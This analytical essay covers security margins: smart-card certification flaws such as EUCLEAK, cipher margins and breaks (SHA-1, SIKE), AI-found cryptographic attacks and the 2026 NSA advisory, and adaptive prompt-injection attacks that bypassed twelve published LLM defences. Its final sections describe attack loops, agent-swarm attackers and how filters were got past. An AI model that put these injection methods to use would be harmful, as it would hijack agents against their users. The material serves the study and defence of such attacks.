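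Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* stressed that speeding up the search for primes was common practice and that only a particular combination of conditions put a product at risk. The security company RSA partly took Infineon's side in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), which notes that the mathematical flaw was subtle and that researchers had only just discovered it. This is a fair defence of the engineers, but it is less helpful to someone who bought the chip because of its certificate.

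The other flaw took much longer to come to light. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, extracted a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they sign in. The device signs each request with a secret key $d$. For every signature the chip picks a fresh random number $k$ and calculates

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod N$$

where $h$ is a digest of the message, $N$ is a public constant, and $r$ and $s$ make up the signature. Anyone who learns $k$ can rearrange the formula and get the key:

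$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod N$$

Infineon's software calculated $k^{-1}$ with a version of Euclid's algorithm whose steps took different amounts of time depending on the input. Roche measured these times from the chip's electromagnetic signals. Infineon had disguised $k$ by multiplying it by a random number, but Roche later explained in a talk that this number had only 32 bits. A computer can search all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities.

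Roche needed two years to develop the attack. Repeating it takes equipment costing about €10,000, a few minutes with the opened device, and a day of calculation, which he thinks more engineering could cut to under an hour. He estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and had gone unnoticed in about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing.

On the certifiers' own table, a fairly generous estimate gives EUCLEAK 14 points for finding the attack (over four months, an expert, specialised equipment) and 12 for repeating it (up to a week, an expert, the same equipment). A certification body might score a few items differently, but the total of 26 is well short of the 31 that the top level requires. For 14 years the chips held a top-level rating that accurately reflected what the laboratories had found but overstated the chips' resistance to attack.

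If the 80 evaluations had been independent and each had even a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 2 percent. Either each evaluation's chance was tiny or the evaluations had much the same blind spot. The second explanation is plausible because the chips used the same software library. The rules also let a laboratory testing a product built on a certified chip take the chip's properties from the earlier certification. In that case, repeating the evaluation would have added little to the chance of finding the flaw.

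The laboratories also had less time than Roche. They tested for about three months, but the rating is supposed to hold against attackers who may spend years. Their documents and open samples make up for some of this. As far as Roche knows, nobody had shown before that an attacker could exploit this form of Euclid's algorithm through such measurements, so the laboratories weren't overlooking a familiar attack. But the varying calculation time that led him to the flaw was visible in his early measurements, and it surprised him in such a sensitive operation.

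The certifiers treat a flaw like this as something to manage. Roche told Infineon, BSI and its French counterpart before he published, and by July 2024 Infineon had tested a fix. BSI then issued new certificates for three Infineon computer security chips with updated software and continued to analyse other products, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported. German identity cards were not vulnerable. A BSI spokesperson said that manufacturers inform their customers where necessary, and that some products can be updated while others have to be handled through risk management. BSI (2026) again certified an Infineon smart-card chip at the top level of vulnerability testing.

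In a presentation on the smart-card table, the laboratory CESTI LETI says that products at the highest level should resist known attacks, which is a more modest goal than being unbreakable. It also says that the state of the art changes extremely quickly. Roche still recommends using the affected YubiKeys over having none. Their main job is to stop phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into signing in on a fake site, and his attack requires physical possession of the device. Even if a product's rating is wrong about a laboratory attack, the product can still do well against the attacks that most of its owners face.

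### A testing laboratory for computer security

*Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories* (Tan, 1999) suggested that somebody should rate computer security the way UL rates safes and alarms. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier doubted that this could work. He told a reporter in 2000 that UL mostly deals with accidents: "Lightning doesn't target your radio. Hackers target your computers." The mailing list Information Security News circulated his remarks.

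UL's safe ratings do deal with intelligent adversaries, so that can't be the whole objection. Schneier (2001), in *Cyber Underwriters Lab?*, compared UL's ratings with those the newly formed Center for Internet Security planned for computer products. He wrote that "actual hotshot safecrackers" test real safes and that their tools don't change much. Attacks on networks change so fast that a rating could be obsolete within weeks. Software has too many features and settings to test, and an update would mean starting the tests again. Products that are secure separately can fail when connected, and many break-ins happen because people configure a product badly or give away a password.

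Schneier's objection to the unit is the most relevant one here. Everybody understands what it means for a safe to hold for 30 minutes, but computer attacks don't take time in the same way. A server with no known weaknesses might be rated 10. Once somebody publishes a way to break in, the effort to repeat the attack is "effectively zero". He asked whether the server's rating would then be 9 or 1.

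The smart-card table offers a partial answer because it scores repetition separately. The scores can reflect how much difference publication makes, and they show that the effort of repeating an attack isn't always zero. EUCLEAK still requires a stolen device and a skilled person with a workbench. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the work that the security company NCC Group put into reproducing it from published research. Schneier's estimate is much closer to the truth for a purely remote attack on software.

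He also gave safes too much credit, if Hilson is right about battery-powered tools. Safecracking tools do change, though more slowly. A rating can also be useful without being a number. A laboratory can publish its criteria and the results of each test, and a buyer can learn a good deal from a pass on a demanding list, even though the pass doesn't cover what the list omits.

The dispute returned in 2015, when Peiter Zatko, a well-known security researcher, left Google to start a project of this kind. The Christian Science Monitor's *An Underwriters Laboratories for cybersecurity is long overdue* welcomed the idea. Errata Security's *CyberUL is a dumb idea* (2015) attributed 95 percent of attacks to simple causes such as phishing and bad passwords, which have little to do with software quality, and most of the rest to victims who hadn't installed updates. If that is right, better-tested products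 would have prevented few of these break-ins. This is a strong argument for spending money elsewhere but a weaker one against ratings, because a bank still cares how strong its vault is even if most thefts happen at the counter.

The following year UL introduced a Cybersecurity Assurance Program for connected products, with testable criteria covering known weaknesses, and Zatko's Cyber Independent Testing Lab prepared to rate 100,000 software applications, according to BreachExchange. Schneier had expected insurers to make some kind of independent testing inevitable. He also thought they would be more realistic about it than anyone selling a seal of approval, because insurers assume that things will go wrong and plan for the consequences.

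## Ciphers with margins set by the best known attack

Cryptographers have kept better margins against people who choose the load than any other engineers have. Someone attacking a cipher can use any method, retry for years and share whatever works. Yet nobody has published a practical way to break AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which became an American standard in 2001. The main reason is that designers can make a cipher vastly harder to attack while adding very little work for its users. But they measure the margin from the best attack they know of, and in 2026 AI systems began finding better attacks.

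### Bits of security

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. It has $n$ bits of security if the best known attack takes about $2^n$ steps. For a good cipher, that attack amounts to trying every key. An AES-128 key has 128 binary digits, so there are $2^{128}$ possible keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The table shows how long it takes to try all the keys of a given length.

| Key length | One machine testing a trillion keys a second | A billion such machines |
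|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 20 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years | 20 minutes |
| 128 bits | $10^{19}$ years | 11 billion years |

Each extra key bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. AES-256 takes about 40 percent more computing to use than AES-128, but that attacker has to do $2^{128}$ times as much work. A similar increase in the steel in a structure adds far less to its safety margin.

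Bits of security are exponents, so cryptographers find the margin by subtracting. If the strongest attacker can manage $2^{80}$ steps, a 128-bit cipher has 48 bits to spare. That is a factor of safety of $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion, compared with five for the wire rope. The figure holds only while nobody knows an attack much faster than trying keys. A faster attack lowers the bits of security without changing the key's length.

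### Seven rounds out of ten

AES with a 128-bit key repeats the same scrambling operation, called a round, 10 times. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how far their methods reach. In 2000, Niels Ferguson and colleagues published an attack on 7 rounds that took about $2^{120}$ steps. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, the best attack in 2026 still reaches only 7 rounds, leaving a margin of three, but it takes $2^{89}$ steps.

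The billion machines in the table could do $2^{89}$ steps in about a week, but the attack is still infeasible because it also requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing under one key. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years. In this case the defender controls part of the load and can reduce it further by changing keys.

In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues published an attack on all 10 rounds of AES-128. It takes about $2^{126}$ steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. Cryptographers count this as a break in the strict sense, but it reduces the margin by only about two bits.

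### Giving the attacker the design

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the attacker knows everything except the key. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but it takes years to replace a design that thousands of people use.

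The principle also makes testing more informative. Anyone can study AES, run it at home and try to break it, and a cryptographer who succeeded would become famous. Researchers can also report attacks that break only shortened versions of the cipher, so they have a good chance of finding a weakness before anyone can exploit it. By contrast, the laboratories that missed the EUCLEAK flaw in certified chips had only a few months for each evaluation.

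Surviving years of open attack is evidence of a cipher's security only if capable people were trying to break it. Green thinks they were for symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one key. Designers deliberately make these ciphers messy and hard to untangle. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without sharing a key first. It needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret. Only a few mathematical problems are known to work, and Green says too few people have studied even the older ones to rule out better attacks.

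### SHA-1's slow decline

SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of 160 bits. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint rather than the whole file. An attacker who finds a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other.

Two files have the same SHA-1 hash by chance with probability $2^{-160}$. Among $N$ files there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so a match becomes likely at around $N = 2^{80}$ files. This was SHA-1's theoretical strength against collisions when it came out in 1995.

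| Year | Result | Cost in SHA-1 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Expected strength | $2^{80}$ |
| 2005 | Collision attack on paper, by Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues | $2^{69}$ |
| 2017 | First real collision, by Marc Stevens and colleagues | $2^{63.1}$ |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision, by Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin | $2^{63.4}$ |

The 2005 attack on SHA-1 cut the work needed to find two inputs with the same fingerprint by a factor of about 2,000. By 2017 the total reduction was a factor of about 120,000, and Stevens and colleagues, at a Dutch research institute and Google, produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint.

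Leurent and Peyrin's collision was more dangerous, although it took slightly more work. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with two different documents and adds data to each until the fingerprints match. Leurent and Peyrin used this to make two encryption keys in different people's names, so that a signature on one was also valid for the other. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, they put the cost at $45,000 on rented graphics processors. They paid about $75,000 because prices were higher at the time and they wasted some computing while preparing the attack.

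Defenders had years of warning before SHA-1's margin failed, which is how people would like a margin to fail. In 2012 Schneier published an estimate by Jesse Walker, an Intel cryptographer, that an ordinary collision would cost about $43,000 by 2021. That was about four times too high, as Leurent and Peyrin's figure for 2020 was $11,000. Chrome stopped accepting website certificates signed with SHA-1 in January 2017, a month before Stevens and colleagues announced their collision. Other software was slower to change, including the encryption program that Leurent and Peyrin attacked.

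### SIKE's sudden collapse

A large quantum computer could break the public-key systems in common use, so the US standards agency NIST has run a long competition for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. One candidate was SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key. NIST advanced it to a fourth round of review in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key from SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

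The smallest version of SIKE was meant to be about as hard to break as AES-128, but an attack broke it in about an hour on one core. An hour is about $2^{43}$ processor cycles, so the attack removed roughly 85 bits of security. Larger keys helped little. The largest version was meant to match AES-256, which would make it $2^{128}$ times as hard to break as the smallest, but the attack took only about 20 times as long, or 21 hours.

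SIKE's method dated from 2011 and had survived about 11 years of public study before Castryck and Decru's attack, which relied on a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. Christophe Petit had given some warning in 2017, when he showed that the extra information the two parties exchange made certain variants weaker. But no series of attacks came gradually closer to breaking SIKE itself, as had happened with SHA-1, so nobody could have extrapolated a date for the break.

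A margin in bits protects against attacks that improve gradually, but it gave almost no protection against a discovery that changed how the attacker's work grows with key length. In structural engineers' terms, SHA-1 met a heavier load than expected, while SIKE had a failure mechanism that nobody knew about.

### Whether the margins are too large

In *Too Much Crypto* (2019), the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson argues that many symmetric ciphers have more rounds than they need. He says designers chose the number of rounds early, when they knew least about their ciphers, and two decades of attacks have given little reason to keep it so high. He also objects to treating an attack that takes $2^{100}$ steps as a danger, since nobody will ever run it. He proposes cutting AES-128 from 10 rounds to 9, the hash function SHA-3 from 24 to 10, and the cipher ChaCha from 20 to 8, which would make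 ChaCha about two and a half times as fast.

The usual argument against cutting rounds is that attacks only get better. The extra rounds add little computing time on most devices, while replacing a broken standard takes years. This seems convincing for AES-128, because dropping one round would save at most a tenth of the computing and use up a third of the margin. It is less convincing for ChaCha, where the best published attacks reach only 7 of the 20 rounds and cutting rounds would save a lot of computing.

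Aumasson's proposals concern symmetric ciphers with a long record of attacks, and SIKE had no rounds to add, so its failure isn't a good argument against them. A better test is whether a new kind of attacker can break more rounds than people could.

### AI systems as codebreakers

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, one of which was an improved attack on 7 rounds of AES. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that earlier attacks build a huge table of intermediate results and look for matches in it. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 values and look up each one. The model found a way to calculate a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each value. This and some further savings made the attack 200 to 800 times faster, a loss of 8 to 10 bits of security.

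The other attack was on HAWK, a candidate in a NIST competition for post-quantum signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The model found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure, which reduced the work needed to break the smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could restore the lost strength by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of its appeal. Green considers this the more important of the two results and notes that the attack combines tools that specialists already had.

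Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. Early runs on AES ended with a report that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy to find, and the model made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas. AES's reputation may discourage people in the same way, in which case its record is clean partly because nobody tried some attacks. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

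So far the evidence mostly supports Aumasson on encryption. The model did not get past 7 rounds of AES. It got an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, to run in under an hour on a desktop computer. The previous best attack needed $2^{86}$ steps. The new one takes far less computation, but it still leaves a margin of 11 rounds.

Attacks on reduced-round AES are more practical when designers use the cipher to build a hash function. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) reports that AI agents found a practical collision for a 6-round version in one common construction. An attacker who can also choose the hash function's starting value can find collisions for 7 rounds in seconds. No victim has to supply $2^{105}$ messages, because a hash function has no secret key and the attacker can do all the computation alone. The full 10 rounds remain unbroken. The margin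 depends on the threat model as well as the cipher, since attacking 7 of the 10 rounds takes trillions of years of the victim's cooperation when AES is used for encryption, but only seconds of computing in this hash setting.

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures and find keys for 1024-bit RSA. That key length is already obsolete, and keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

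### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects US government secrets, told owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other US offices, the NSA said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

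In their own account on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the papers Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind those standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

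The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms or give the cost of an attack. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. NIST (2026) also issued a statement, but according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), it names no algorithms and doesn't seem to address the private findings.

Outsiders have had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a form of public-key cryptography that protects much of the web, are broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told organisations to look for uses of curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and accepted P-384 and 3072-bit RSA as stopgaps. This is suggestive, but the agency described its list as algorithms outside its approved sets, so a curve could be listed without being newly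 broken. Soghoian notes that Schneier has since written that a reliable source told him P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said after a briefing that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring, the problem RSA depends on. That conclusion is too strong, given DeepMind's work on 1024-bit keys, though the progress may well not extend to longer keys.

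If Valsorda is right, the benefit of following the advice to use P-384 depends on the kind of weakness. The best published attack takes about $2^{128}$ steps on a 256-bit curve and about $2^{192}$ on a 384-bit curve. The extra 64 bits are valuable if the new attack gradually reduces security, as happened with SHA-1, but they might add very little if it resembles the attack on SIKE. Valsorda treats both P-384 and RSA as temporary.

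A margin also has to last as long as the secret must be kept, because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once a better attack appears. Bellovin observes that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while most people don't need to protect their shopping history for that long.

### Stopping the search

The New York Times reported that the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The labs' joint statement mentions neither the request nor a pause. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. Reuters reported the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all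 paused (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do such work and seeing their findings first.

VandeHei reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some officials fear China could steal the work. This is a serious reason for caution, because someone who steals an attack doesn't have to do the work of discovering it.

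*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few labs, and that confidence in a cipher comes from its surviving scrutiny. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The labs cite her in their statement.

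Her argument is strongest for ciphers that people can still change. If someone finds an attack on HAWK before it is adopted, its designers have some more work to do, but the same attack found ten years later could expose millions of users. For cryptography already in use, a short delay in publishing gives defenders time to replace it. A long delay can mislead outsiders, who judge a cipher by the best published attack. If the best attacks are secret, the published margin overstates the real one. This was always possible, since nobody outside the NSA knows what its mathematicians have found.

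The weaknesses behind the December warning already existed when people considered the affected systems safe. The algorithms have not changed, and the margin shrank because somebody discovered them. Such a margin depends on what attackers know, and therefore on who can search for weaknesses. For $100,000 and a few days of computing, a person without specialist training can now direct a search that used to require years of expertise. Designers can use the same tools to find weaknesses first, but that helps only if they can replace a weak system before attackers attack it.

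### What language models lack

AES has an exact specification, so two correct implementations turn the same message and key into the same output, and anyone can check whether an attacker has found the key. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "behaves as intended" for a language model. Testers can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and a developer may change the model before they finish testing.

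The larger difference is in how much work an attacker's search takes. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key and barely affects the user. No known setting makes a language model's safeguards that much harder to break with so little effect on users. A stricter filter may stop more attacks, but it also blocks more legitimate requests, and an attacker may need only a few easy attempts to find wording that gets through. After a successful attack, the developer can't simply change a key, but has to retrain the model or alter its filters and then find out whether the change worked.

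Developers can still adopt Kerckhoffs's principle by giving skilled attackers a full description of a defence, letting them revise their attacks, and publishing the attacks that succeed. A defence that survived this for years would have the same kind of evidence behind it as AES, but few models stay in service that long.

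## Twelve language-model defences retested by attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published language-model defences. Like cryptographers testing a cipher, they assumed that the attacker could know how each defence works, and they kept revising their attacks to get through. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

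Two of the defences guard against jailbreaks. The researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attacker wants the agent to do something the user never asked for, such as forwarding private files.

### How the attackers adapted

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the best attempts and revises them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

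- **Gradients.** A program uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording bring a failure closer. This is unreliable for text, and the researchers used it against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking language model makes five attempts in a row, sees the result of each, and gets a reward for the best one. Training on many such sessions improves it. The researchers also gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
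- **Search.** One language model rewrites earlier attempts in light of what happened, and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The attack on a defence called Data Sentinel shows why the revisions matter. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it. The attacking model's early attempts all failed, so a tester who stopped then would have rated the defence as excellent. Midway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker soon refined them into a reliable attack.

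### Results for the twelve defences

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction that a computer has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example jailbreaks | 100% |
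| StruQ | Trains the model on example injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

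Most of these rates are the share of attacked tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. MELON's figure is for an attacker who knows how the defence works. Without that knowledge, the search reached 76 percent against MELON.

Attack success rose most against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated jobs for agents, succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these two defences, while the search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The 1 percent figure comes from a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attacks got past Spotlighting in 28 percent of cases and Prompt Sandwiching in 21 percent. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini they never worked, even without a defence, so they could not show whether adding one helped.

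Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They generally followed each defence's original evaluation, so a successful attack can mean getting a harmful answer in one test and a chosen phrase in another. They also picked whichever attack seemed most likely to work. PIGuard's 71 percent therefore doesn't show that it is a better defence than Circuit Breakers, which faced a different attack on a different task. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary jobs that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74 percent without a defence to 39 percent.

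People were better attackers than the search program. At least one person succeeded in all 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both tried, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many people worked on each combination and the search ran only once. Most of the competitors' submissions failed, but an attacker needs only one success. With MELON in place, no more than 2.4 percent of submissions succeeded on any model, and a developer could truthfully publish that low rate.

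### Why a fixed set of attacks measures the wrong thing

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on some earlier model. Designers of a defence know these attacks and often train or tune the defence on them or on similar ones. If few of these attacks succeed, that shows the defence handles familiar attacks, but a real attacker looks for new ones.

Researchers had already made this mistake with images. They published one defence after another against small, deliberate changes to a picture, and other researchers broke them with variants of known attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study that broke thirteen image defences even though their designers had already used adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in several other areas, including defences against people who corrupt a model's training data.

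The lesson was harder to apply to text. With images, a short program can find harmful changes better than any person, so a strong test is easy to run. On text, similar programs are slow and expensive to run, and they often do worse than skilled people. Researchers therefore tested defences against collections of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget and didn't adjust it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the state of image research ten years earlier.

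Training a model on newly generated attacks doesn't necessarily protect it against other kinds. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, used an automated attacker to produce training examples for a small model. The attacker mostly reused two formats that worked, and the model learned to resist those. The success rate of a family of attacks that the researchers had kept out of training rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

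### Tests in 2026

AutoDojo is a cheap, automatic adaptive attack. A language model writes an injection and revises it for six rounds, given only how often each version worked. It has no access to the agent's internals and isn't told which defence is running. Ma and colleagues tested AutoDojo on ten defences and five models. The table shows the share of attacked cases in which the attack succeeded against three filters protecting GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

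| Filter | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

PIGuard did much better here than in the earlier test, where 71 percent of attacks succeeded. The models and tasks were different, and the attacker here was much weaker. Nasr's earlier search could make 800 queries and see the filter's confidence in each decision.

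The user's request also made a large difference. 17.3 percent of attacks got past PIGuard when the request specified exactly what to do, compared with 54.2 percent when it told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as the tasks on a to-do list. An injected instruction can look like ordinary content in such a document, so a filter has little to detect. People often delegate work to agents this way, so an attacker can wait for a suitable request.

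A study by He and colleagues measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for seven defences. For each defence, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one, then averaged the results. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the success rate rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. On another, Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points, for an average gap of 15.8 points across the two models. Some of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them.

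Comparing results within the 40 cases avoids this problem. Six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 32.1 percent on Qwen3-4B with no defence and 33.8 percent with PIGuard. On the fixed attacks, PIGuard had cut the success rate from 33.3 to 3.3 percent.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, are unusually careful to claim robustness only to fixed attacks. Their method trains a model to respond to text containing an injection as it would have responded to the clean text. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks on Google's Gemma from 39.5 to 1.0 percent. They also tried an adaptive attack that learns by reinforcement, but in most of their set-ups every attempt scored zero, so the attacker had no partial success to learn from. They left these runs out of their results because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

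### Whether a finite cost counts as security

Nasr and colleagues studied whether each defence works, and deliberately didn't study how much computing it takes to break. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computing an attack needs if that amount is beyond current technology, as it is for a good cipher. But they don't think a defence offers that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a defence that eventually fails if the attacker keeps trying "reduces incidents; it does not bound them".

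A TL-15 safe isn't secure by this standard either, but it is worth buying if the police arrive in time. Most attackers have limited time, money and skill, and some of them give up. *Gandalf the Red* accounts for this in its threat model. It treats attackers and legitimate users separately, follows an attack over several steps, and counts inconvenience to users against a defence. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

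Their data show how much work the defences added for the attacker. The table gives the share of tasks the search broke and the median number of queries it needed when it succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: broken | Queries | GPT-5 Mini: broken | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
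| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

On Gemini, the attacker needed one more query against Spotlighting than with no defence. PIGuard more than tripled the number of queries needed, but nearly halved the work the agent completed. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini, with no defence, added more queries than any of the defences did and hardly affected the work completed. Nasr and colleagues believe that an attacker with a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, though they haven't shown it.

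An attacker who sends 46 suspicious emails to one company's assistant will probably attract attention, but may be able to practise in private instead. Anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's detector, rent access to the same language model and work on an attack until it succeeds. The company then receives one email, and its monitoring can't detect the earlier attempts. A rehearsed attack can still fail, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do.

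The effort needed to break a defence also depends on the attacker. By late 2026 the old fixed attacks almost never worked on leading models. Attacks that people devised in a public competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time when testers reused them on recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) then used 16 AI agents as attackers, which shared notes and had 20 queries each. The table shows how often a model resisted the first 150 queries, over 100 tasks.

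| Defending model | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

A developer who used only the two weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. The model resisted 87 percent of attacks from an equally capable attacker within 150 queries, and 66 percent within the full 320. The first 150 queries broke 13 tasks and the next 170 broke another 21, so the attacker's progress showed no sign of slowing.

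The attacker did even better when it could reuse what had worked. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35 percent of attacks by Gemini 4 Argon when the attacker had no earlier methods to draw on, and 5 percent when the attacker could record each success and use it on later tasks.

Kurakin and colleagues had the attacker request harmless, irrelevant actions, so these are not rates of harmful behaviour. A model may be less likely to treat such requests as suspicious. The researchers also switched off Google's additional defences.

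### Defences that have held so far

RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains a model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92 percent of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.75 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. The model remained about as useful for ordinary work. But the designers tested RETA themselves, on 40 cases per model. The best attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded in three of the 40, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 20 percent. In some of the failures, the model correctly described the injected request as untrustworthy but still carried it out.

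The evidence for two other defences is also limited. *MINE* (2026) tested a filter against an attack built with full knowledge of the filter's method and settings. The attack succeeded 4.76 percent of the time on short documents and 23.20 percent on long ones. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system whose structure is supposed to prevent outside text from authorising an action. No adaptive attacker authorised an action, but the test had only 30 scenarios and a budget of ten.

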